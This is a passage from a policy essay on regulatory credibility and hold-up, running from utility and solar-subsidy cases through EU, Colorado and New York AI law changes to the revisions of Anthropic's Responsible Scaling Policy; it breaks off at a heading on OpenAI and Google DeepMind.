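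Investors who expect this hold-up ask for more at the start. If they see an even chance that the government will make such a cut as soon as they have built, it has to promise 18 a year to offer the same average return. The higher price makes a cut more tempting for the government.

Spiller and Tommasi (2004) explain in *The Institutions of Regulation* why utilities are so exposed to government decisions made after they invest. Their pipes and cables are worth little anywhere else, economies of scale leave few suppliers in each place, and nearly every voter pays a utility bill. A government can take most of the value of a utility's investment without seizing anything, by holding down prices or demanding extra investment. Companies that expect this build only where they can earn their money back quickly, and they skimp on maintenance.

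One of their examples is Azurix, which paid almost $440 million in 1999 to run water services in the Province of Buenos Aires. It gave up the concession about two years later and went to international arbitration. Azurix said the province had broken written promises on tariffs and on investment in waterworks.

### What persuaded telephone companies to invest

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that companies do not make long-term investments without credible commitment from the government, but that quite different kinds of regulation can provide it. According to Stern and Cubbin (2004), in *Regulatory effectiveness*, a review of later research, Levy and Spiller thought three restraints had to be in place together:

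- limits on what the regulator may decide
- formal or informal obstacles to changing the regulatory system
- institutions, such as courts, that enforce both

When Britain privatised British Telecom in 1984, it seemed poorly placed to promise investors stable rules. The party in power controlled Parliament and could change any law, and the courts rarely overruled regulators. But British courts had long upheld contracts. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, describe how the government used this tradition by writing the rules on prices and access into the company's licence. The regulator could not change the licence against the company's wishes without involving other agencies.

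Investment jumped, but the licence may not explain the whole increase. Spiller and Vogelsang accept that the Conservatives' repeated election victories may also have reassured investors.

Other countries offered investors too little protection or too much. Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, reports that Argentina kept wide discretion over its telephone companies and only three outside investors wanted to take them over. Jamaica's licence assured its telephone company of a very high return and a long monopoly. Spiller warns that these generous terms might give a future government a reason to renegotiate.

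Levy and Spiller also found that commitment may require inflexible rules. A country with trusted courts and officials can let its regulator use some judgement, but a country without them may have to write all its rules in advance and keep to them. This is awkward for AI regulation because rules written in advance go out of date fastest.

Five case studies cannot show how much each restraint contributes, and the years after 1994 were discouraging. Many developing countries set up new regulatory agencies, but Stern and Cubbin note that they did not prevent a crisis over private power contracts in Asia or the collapse of energy regulation in Argentina. Private investment in electricity in developing and former communist countries rose from $1 billion in 1992 to $44 billion in 1997, then fell to $5.5 billion in 2002. Argentina's government sidelined its regulators during its crisis, so having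 an agency was not enough without someone who could enforce its decisions.

### Spain's solar tariffs

In 2007 Spain's Royal Decree 661/2007 guaranteed solar and wind plants a price for their electricity. For solar, that price was well above the market price. The decree largely exempted existing plants from later reviews of the guaranteed price. Companies built several times more solar capacity than the government had planned for, and consumers' bills did not cover the cost.

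The government began cutting the payments in 2010 and repealed the decree in 2013 and 2014. The new scheme capped existing plants' returns at 7.4% before tax and left the cap open to further cuts, as PV Tech's *Spain passes retroactive solar investment caps* reported.

Spanish courts dismissed virtually all investors' claims over cuts to feed-in tariffs in full, according to Silván and Manzanedo (2025) in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*. The Supreme Court held that the 2013/14 solar cuts were not retroactive, although three of the seven judges dissented, according to PV Tech's *Spain Supreme Court rules 2013/14 solar FiT cuts were not retroactive*.

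Foreign investors could also seek arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, to which Spain belonged. They brought more than 50 claims totaling over €10 billion, according to Chambers' *Investor–State Arbitration 2025* (2025). Spain argued that the cuts were necessary and proportionate, but several tribunals ordered it to pay compensation.

Collecting the money has been much harder. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that this kind of arbitration between EU investors and EU states is incompatible with EU law. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys says Spain has largely blocked enforcement inside the EU on this basis, while courts elsewhere have upheld the awards. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal, as Economía Digital's *El Supremo de EEUU da un revés a España* (2026) reported.

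In October a Singapore court rejected another appeal by Spain, this one over €291 million. By then 27 awards worth €1.75 billion were still unpaid, according to El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026). Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) puts the total above €2.3 billion with interest and legal costs.

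The effect on later investment is harder to establish than the anger of the investors. In 2013 the manager of a Danish energy fund told The World (2013) that new investments in Spain were out of the question because the country was "not stable enough". Investment did fall sharply that year, but figures from Bloomberg New Energy Finance in the magazine IPE show large falls elsewhere too:

| Country | Clean energy investment in 2012 | In 2013 | Change |
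|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | $3.1 billion | $1.1 billion | −65% |
| Italy | $15.2 billion | $4.1 billion | −73% |
| Germany | $26.2 billion | $14.1 billion | −46% |
| France | $6.2 billion | $4.1 billion | −34% |
| United Kingdom | $11.6 billion | $13.1 billion | +13% |

Investment in Germany nearly halved even though the government was keeping its promises to existing plants. Several governments were also restricting subsidies for new projects, which would reduce investment even if everyone trusted them. The Spanish figure alone therefore can't show how much the broken promise reduced investment.

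In *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments*, Sendstad, Hagspiel and colleagues (2021) studied EU support schemes from 2000 to 2017. They compared changes in investment between countries that cut subsidies retroactively and those that didn't. They estimated that a retroactive cut reduced the rate of investment by about 45% for solar power and 16% for onshore wind.

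This is the best evidence here that investors punish a government for changing the terms. It is an average across countries, not an estimate for Spain. Governments that cut subsidies retroactively were often short of money, which could itself deter investors, so the effect of lost trust may be somewhat smaller than this average.

Distrust can also make borrowing more expensive. DiaCore (2016), an EU research project, found that the cost of capital for onshore wind in 2014 ranged from 3.5% in Germany to 12% in Greece. Repaying €100 over 20 years at those rates would take about €7 a year in Germany and over €13 in Greece. Greece's debt crisis explains much of that gap, but the gap still shows how much doubts about a government can add to the cost of projects that need most of their money at the start.

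### Opposite fears about AI rules

The owner of a data centre fears that AI rules will tighten. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, for example, would leave it with capacity it could not use as planned. A company that has paid for audits or safety staff fears that the rules will be repealed.

Data centres are less exposed to hold-up than solar plants in some ways. The owner can sell or move the chips, though not the building or its grid connection, and can switch from training models to running them. The owner also needs a shorter guarantee, since large technology companies write off their servers over about five or six years. But a worldwide cap on training would reduce the value of the chips everywhere, so the owner would recover less by selling them.

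A government's motives for changing an AI rule are also harder to judge than Spain's were when it cut solar subsidies in 2013. Spain was not responding to a new danger from solar panels, but a government that tightens an AI rule may have learned something alarming about the models. Investors lose the same money either way, and they can't easily tell whether the change is justified or opportunistic.

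The opposite fear, that a rule will be postponed, is clearest among auditing companies. The Illinois audit requirement starts in 2028, so an auditor has to hire and train people before it has any customers. If the state postponed the requirement, those people would have no work. The auditor would then wait longer before hiring for the next requirement, and there might be too few auditors for the law to work.

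### When waiting is cheaper than complying

Suppose preparing for a new AI law costs a company 10. Being unprepared when the law starts to apply costs it 15, in fines, rushed work and lost sales. The company thinks there is a chance q that the government will delay or repeal the law first. Waiting then costs 15(1 − q) on average, so preparing is worthwhile only if

15(1 − q) > 10,

which means that q has to be below one third. If q is 20%, waiting costs 12 on average and the company prepares. If q is 40%, waiting costs 9 and it does not.

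Every delay that companies observe gives them a reason to raise their estimate of q. To see what this does to a whole industry, suppose the cost of preparing varies evenly between 5 and 15 from one company to the next, and each delay adds 20 percentage points to q:

| Delays so far | Expected chance of another delay or repeal (q) | Highest preparation cost worth paying | Companies that prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
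| 0 | 10% | 13.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 30% | 10.5 | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 | 25% |

After two delays, three-quarters of the industry is unready. Its trade associations can truthfully tell the government that applying the law on time would cause chaos, which is a good argument for a third delay. As in Obstfeld's model of exchange rates, expectations can bring about the result. Suppose a government always postpones when fewer than half of companies are ready. If companies expect it to keep the deadline, they will prepare and it will have no reason to postpone, but if they expect a delay, they will wait and it will postpone.

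Larger fines would be a risky solution. If being unprepared cost 30 instead of 15, the company in the first example would prepare as long as q was below two thirds, but a government would find it even harder to impose those fines on an industry that was not ready. It would probably work better to give prepared companies a benefit that they keep even if the rules are delayed. If public agencies preferred suppliers that had passed an audit, and this was worth 4 to the company, preparing would cost it a net 6 and be worthwhile as long as q was below 60%.

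The example overstates the losses from short delays because it treats them like repeals. If a law takes effect a year late but unchanged, a company that prepared for it loses little more than a year's interest and some salaries. The company loses much more if legislators use the delay to rewrite the requirements.

### Remedies and what they cost

Governments have often tried to reassure investors by creating independent agencies. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, found that such agencies spread across Europe partly because governments wanted to make their commitments more credible when they privatised utilities. But Spiller points out that an independent agency could bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes, so its powers need limits.

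The World Bank's *Mitigating Regulatory Risk in Telecommunications* adds that this model needs a strong administrative tradition, impartial courts and commitments that survive a change of government. A telephone regulator generally needed 30 or more professional staff. An AI regulator would have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire experts.

A transition period gives companies, such as the owner of a data centre, time to change their plans before a rule applies. It also gives opponents longer to get the rule repealed and leaves the public without the rule's protection in the meantime. In the compliance example, a long transition would do harm if the effect of a higher q outweighed the savings on preparation.

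Governments can also exempt existing investments from new rules (grandfathering). The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict national standards for new power plants and left most existing ones to the states. Many old coal plants ran for decades, partly because any replacement would have had to meet the stricter standards. If an AI law exempted data centres built before a certain date, developers would have a strong reason to finish as many as possible before then.

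In *Green capacity investment under subsidy withdrawal risk*, Nagy, Hagspiel and Kort found a related effect in a model of subsidies. When a company faces a higher risk of losing its subsidy, it invests sooner but builds less. Total investment can therefore look healthy for a while even though uncertainty is making projects smaller.

Compensation lets a government change its rules as long as it pays investors for their losses. This suits AI better than a promise never to change the rules. But Spain's unpaid awards show that a right to compensation is worth much less if investors need more than a decade and several foreign courts to collect the money. Taxpayers also end up insuring a risk that investors might otherwise have avoided.

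The strongest protection is a stabilisation clause, a contract term that exempts a project from later changes in the law or makes the government pay for their effects. Oil and mining companies often ask for one in countries whose courts they distrust. A large AI developer could ask for one in return for building a data centre, particularly if several countries were competing to host it.

### How a guarantee can block a safety rule

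In 2000 Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey signed oil pipeline agreements that promised to compensate the companies if later laws made the project less profitable. Amnesty International objected that this promise could make it expensive to improve protection for workers and local people. In 2003 the companies agreed to limit their use of the compensation clause against human rights, health and safety rules.

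Having to compensate firms can deter a government from making a worthwhile rule if the compensation covers profits lost to competitors. Suppose an AI safety rule would prevent expected harm of 8. It would cost one developer 5 in extra safety work and another 20 in profits, which would go to competitors with safer models. The country would gain 3 overall, because the lost profits only move from one company to another. A government that had to compensate the developer for everything would pay 25 to prevent harm of 8, and would probably drop the rule. If it owed only the 5 for safety work, it could still afford to act.

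After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power plants by 2022. In 2021 it agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion to settle their claims, including one that the Swedish company Vattenfall had brought under the Energy Charter Treaty.

The threat of a claim can also delay a rule in a country that nobody has sued. In February 2013 New Zealand's government said it would introduce plain packaging for cigarettes, but only after legal challenges to Australia's law were resolved. A tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia in December 2015, and New Zealand passed its own law the following September. The failed claim had contributed to a delay of more than three years.

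That would be a very long delay for an AI rule. A guarantee against lowering a compute cap would be even worse, because better algorithms would weaken the cap for as long as the guarantee lasted.

Governments should therefore promise AI investors compensation rather than a fixed limit. They could compensate a data centre's owner for part of what it spent on equipment, but not for lost profits, and reduce the amount as the chips age. The owner would still bear some of the risk, so it would have a reason to design a building it could use for something other than large training runs. This promise would not help companies that had invested in compliance. They need some assurance that the rules will not be weakened, which governments can more easily give while remaining free to tighten the rules later.

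### What AI companies say and what they do

Companies have a reason to exaggerate the damage that uncertainty does, since complaining may get them weaker rules. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies in various industries about the EU's deregulation campaign. Many businesses that had demanded the campaign complained that it was too slow, costly and complicated. The interviews show what companies want from the EU, but they do not measure cancelled or postponed investment.

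In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. Their complaint was reasonable, because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late.

Uncertainty about the final standards can discourage companies from preparing, just as doubt about whether a law will last can. Suppose the company in the compliance example also sees a one-in-four chance that its preparations will fail to meet the final standards. It will then prepare only if q is below one ninth. Delaying the deadline can give officials time to finish the standards, but it also gives companies reason to expect that other deadlines will move.

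Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks welcomed the EU's decision to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. That fits the compliance example, in which an unprepared company gains most from a delay. But a bank that had prepared might also welcome lower running costs, so a bank's approval is weak evidence of how ready it was.

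Companies' spending is better evidence, though it can still mislead. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models, citing legal uncertainties. Twelve days later it told investors it would spend between $66 billion and $72 billion on capital investment that year, having raised the lower figure from $64 billion. European rules had not stopped Meta from expanding. But most of that money was for the United States, so the forecast doesn't show whether Meta would have built more in Europe under clearer rules.

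Meta has also withheld products. The terms for its Llama 4 models denied companies based in the EU a licence to any model that handles images as well as text, which ruled out both models Meta released in April 2025. The restriction harmed European developers and was more than a lobbying claim. It could still have been a bargaining tactic, and data protection law may have mattered more to Meta's decision than the AI Act.

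The EU's postponement could allow a proper test of whether delaying some duties makes companies doubt the rest of the law. Duties for high-risk systems moved to later dates, but Clancy reports that banks still had to tell customers about chatbots from August 2026. Researchers could compare compliance spending on delayed and undelayed duties before and after the announcement, much as Sendstad and colleagues compared countries. If companies also cut back on preparing for the undelayed duties, that would be good evidence that it does.

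## What happened to AI statutes under pressure in Europe and the United States

Companies that expected AI laws to be delayed or changed have often been right. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Colorado postponed and then replaced its AI Act, New York rewrote its law on frontier models, and the EU postponed the heaviest duties in its AI Act. Meanwhile, members of Congress drafted bills to override state laws. In several of these cases, politicians worried about losing business, but some of the laws also had faults that needed fixing.

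### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or controlling a safety function in a lift. Companies that supply systems for these uses must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make sure people can oversee them. Under the 2024 text, these duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems built into regulated products.

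The Commission proposed new dates in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, a delay of 12 months.

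The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards turn broad requirements, such as accuracy, into tests that a company can run, and a company that follows the standards is presumed to comply. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date without them would have raised costs too much. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) adds that the changes followed "sustained industry pressure".

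The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, or by the two new dates at the latest. Members of the European Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Fixed dates gave companies a clear deadline but denied the public an earlier start if the standards were ready early.

Parliament backed its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. In June it approved the final deal by only 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The two members who steered the text through Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's announcement of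 the vote. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the deal extended some timelines while preserving the Act's structure.

Outside Parliament, some critics objected to the Act and others to the omnibus. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time. Some civil society groups saw the omnibus as a retreat from hard-won rights.

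The omnibus also changed what some of the rules require:

- Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.
- AI that merely assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- AI in machinery mostly leaves the Act. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2028.
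- The Commission can switch off particular requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

The last change makes the rules easier to loosen in future, because the Commission can do so by delegated act. It has to keep the level of protection the same, but companies can now ask the Commission for relief instead of having to persuade legislators.

The delay also gives companies 16 more months to launch stand-alone high-risk systems that may never have to comply. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The exemption therefore matters less for software that companies update often.

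### New bans and stronger supervision

The omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban followed an outcry over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported McNamara as saying the EU had "drawn a red line". The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

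A company breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to produce such material, or if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material and lacks adequate safeguards. The ban can therefore cover a general image generator even if its maker never meant it to be used that way. Businesses, public bodies and professionals also break the rule if they use a system to make the material. The Act does not cover purely personal use, though criminal law may.

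The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. The omnibus also widened the role of the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on these models. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It can also supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

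The law, which the Commission proposed mainly to reduce burdens, also tightened some rules. But hardly any company would publicly defend an app that digitally undresses strangers, so the ban is weak evidence about whether legislators would tighten a rule that costs major companies a lot.

### More time, the same requirements

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gained time. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, so delaying it does not fix the problem she sees.

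Her criticism is persuasive for stand-alone systems, whose suppliers will face largely the same requirements in December 2027 that legislators adopted in 2024. It is less persuasive for machinery, which gets a different set of rules, and for products that no longer count as high-risk under the narrower definition of a safety component.

If Raposo is right, companies will ask for another delay even after the standards are finished. Most complaints should stop at that point if late standards were the real problem. Under the preamble, the Commission should have its supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays. But the preamble sets no penalty if the Commission fails, and companies and the public would bear the consequences.

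### Attempts to override American state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on most commercial matters. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then took a different approach by signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state statute, but it can make one less certain because the state may have to defend it in court.

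In June 2026, three House Republicans and three House Democrats released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI.

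The House draft would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and explain how they manage catastrophic risks. They could owe up to $1 million a day for violations, whereas New York's law sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the House draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Even if the federal duties were stricter than today's state laws, no state could go further when a new danger appeared. His objection is strongest where Congress is slow to act, and it has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI.

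*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on a separate bill in September. The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. Companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Negotiators had not yet published a text.

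By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither proposal. California's law remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What a three-year override promises

With a temporary override, Congress promises the states that they will get their power back. They would probably not have to pass their laws again, because a federal law that overrides a state law normally suspends it without repealing it. In 1886 the Supreme Court held that Louisiana's insolvency law took effect again once Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy act that had suspended it.

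The states have reason to doubt the promise. In 1998 Congress barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. By then companies had built their prices around the exemption, and politicians did not want to be responsible for a new tax on internet bills. A federal override of state AI laws could gain supporters in the same way, as companies organised their safety work around the federal rules.

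The expiry date still gives the states some leverage. Extending the override would take another bill in Congress, which its opponents would only have to block. Supporters of federal duties would also have a reason to make those duties work well, since poor results would strengthen the case for letting the states regulate again.

Companies would get a single set of rules on developing AI for only three years, less than the five or six years over which large technology companies write off their servers. If Congress let the override lapse, the suspended state laws could all return on the same day. A company could therefore reasonably keep complying with the strictest state law throughout, in which case the override would save it little money.

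A federal bill can weaken state laws even if Congress never passes it. In the earlier compliance example, a company prepares only if it thinks the chance of delay or repeal is below one third. Each new federal draft could raise the company's estimate for every state law the draft would cover.

### Colorado replaces its AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado passed its AI Act, the first broad American law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. At a special session that August, they could agree only to delay the law.

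The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) delayed the start of the state's AI law from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The delay gave supporters and opponents another legislative session to negotiate. A working group that included legislators and officials from the governor's and attorney general's offices tried to resolve the deadlock.

A federal court then blocked enforcement of the law on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge went ahead, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The business consultancy Enterprise DNA (2026) says xAI brought the challenge and the US Justice Department later joined the case.

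Legislators introduced a replacement four days after the court order. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the Senate passed the replacement by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction. The original act therefore never took effect, and the new act's duties start on 1 January 2027.

The 2024 act would have required developers of AI systems and organisations using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The replacement removes that duty, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. People still get a notice when AI plays a significant part in such a decision. If the decision goes against them, they can ask for an explanation, correct wrong personal data and request a human review, which the organisation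 has to offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Politicians gave both competition and better drafting as reasons for amending Colorado's AI law. The governor's office said the bill would keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) notes that many people in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid the state. James Coleman, a sponsor of the bill, said it reflected years of work to find rules that protect consumers and are reasonable for businesses to follow.

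Colorado's new law could repeat one of the EU's mistakes. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027, the day the duties start, to write the detailed rules on explanations and human review, so companies might not see the final rules until they have to comply.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it unless legislators replaced its whole text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). As a compromise, she signed the original bill in December 2025 and legislators agreed to pass a second bill rewriting it, which she signed on 27 March 2026.

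Hochul explained that the original would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Her complaint might justify clearer definitions, but the rewrite went further. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists these changes:

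- The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.
- The definition of a large developer now depends on yearly revenue above $500 million, as in California. It previously depended on computation.
- Enforcement will not begin until January 2027.

The June version had also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California has no such ban, and the rewrite removed New York's. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is much shorter than California's 15 days. They also gave a state agency power to write further rules.

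Technology companies lobbied for the changes. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the final text to both this pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. Hochul presented the match with California's law as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states.

That match could make both laws more durable. A developer that has to publish a safety framework in California gains little if New York repeals the same requirement, so it has less reason to lobby for repeal. But states may hesitate to go beyond the common text. Illinois has done so anyway by requiring independent audits, a requirement that New York's legislators had dropped from their earlier drafts.

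### The changes compared

| Law | What changed | Procedure | Time since adoption | Direction | Who had relied on the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Start moved by 12 to 16 months | New EU legislation | 2 years | Looser | Companies that prepared early and the bodies that would check their products |
| EU AI Act, prohibitions | Ban on intimate imagery without consent and child abuse material | The same legislation | 2 years | Tighter | Makers of image tools that had no adequate safeguards |
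| Colorado AI Act, first change | Start moved by 5 months | Statute passed in a special session | 15 months | Looser | Companies preparing for February 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act, second change | Duty of care removed and start moved by 6 months | Replacement statute, after a court order | 2 years | Looser | Companies that had prepared, and residents expecting protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | Text largely replaced and fines cut by 90% | Second statute, agreed before the governor signed the first | 3 months after signature | Mostly looser | Almost nobody |
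| State frontier laws (House draft, not enacted) | Three-year override, with federal duties instead | Act of Congress | 8 months after California's law | Mixed | Developers already complying in California |

New York's case is the least damaging to credibility, because everyone involved knew before the governor signed that the text would change. A company would have been unwise to spend money complying with the June version. In Colorado, by contrast, a company could have prepared for February 2026, only to see the date move twice and the central duty then disappear.

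Almost every loosening in the table that became law affected a duty that had not yet taken effect. This helped opponents, who could describe the expected costs when nobody could yet point to a person the duty had protected. The EU's AI literacy duty is an exception, because legislators softened it after it took effect in February 2025. California left much less time for a reversal, since SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it. Its main duties remain intact, although developers won large concessions while it was still a bill.

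### Erosion or correction

A correction fixes a fault in a statute that would need fixing even if no other government were competing for AI companies. Erosion lowers protection because politicians fear that keeping the protection would send business elsewhere. A single amendment can do both, and politicians have an obvious reason to describe erosion as correction.

One way to judge a change to a law is whether it addresses the flaw used to justify it. The EU's new dates do this fairly well, since a supplier would struggle to show compliance before the standards and national authorities existed. But late standards can't explain the weaker AI literacy duty, which didn't depend on them. Legislators justified weakening it by citing the burden on smaller companies, yet they relaxed it for large ones too. Vague wording doesn't explain New York's 90% cut in fines, either.

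Another sign, though an inconclusive one, is which companies got relief. The EU postponed duties that many European manufacturers and banks would have faced, and kept its rules on general-purpose models, whose leading developers are mostly American. This is the pattern we would expect if the EU was protecting its own industry, but also if it was delaying only the rules that companies lacked guidance to follow. The Commission already had a code of practice for general-purpose models by July 2025, while the standards for high-risk systems were still missing.

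Colorado offers a slightly better test of whether legislators weaken AI laws for fear of losing mobile companies. Its replacement law freed developers from the duty of care, and some of them could plausibly have stopped selling in the state. But it also freed hospitals, landlords and local employers, which can't easily leave. Fear of losing companies doesn't fully explain why the law freed them too, although complaints about cost might. The court order also matters, because if legislators had done nothing, the state could have ended up with no enforceable law.

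On this evidence, the EU's delay looks mostly like a correction of a failure that European institutions and governments helped cause. Colorado's second change and the cut in New York's fines look more like erosion, though neither state abandoned regulation.

The clearest evidence on the EU will come in 2027. If the standards are ready well before December and legislators still postpone the duties, they can no longer credibly blame late standards. If the standards are late again, a second delay will be harder to interpret, partly because company experts do much of the work on the committees that write the standards. Researchers could then check whether the companies asking for more time had also slowed the standards down.

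## Company safety commitments that their authors can rewrite

A company that has promised to hold back dangerous models needs only its own board's approval to weaken that promise, whereas legislators who want to weaken an AI statute have to win a vote. This makes voluntary promises the easiest AI rules to abandon. They also have the clearest record of changes, because companies publish each version and anyone can compare them.

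METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) developed the idea of a policy in which a developer states which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying or scaling up models until those protections improved. METR thought widespread adoption would significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI researchers Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

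### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need stricter safeguards than an ordinary chatbot. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not provide the required safeguards in time (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

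Each major version gave more weight to what other developers were doing:

| Version | Rule on pausing | How competitors' conduct could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
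| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

To use the clause in version 2.0, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. It never used the clause and instead rewrote the policy, which required neither step.

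Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. The company also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, though it says the goals are "not hard commitments".

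The remaining promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team. These promises would not apply in the most likely kind of race. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all four have them is only 24%, which leaves a 76% chance that at least one does not, and one is enough to release Anthropic from its promise.

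Version 3.0 also frees Anthropic from its commitment when it doesn't know how careful its competitors are. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to identify a careless competitor before lowering its safeguards. Now it has to match its close competitors only if it has strong evidence that none of them is careless. Like any outsider, it rarely knows that much about a rival's unreleased models. In April it added that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it did not promise to pause.

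### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

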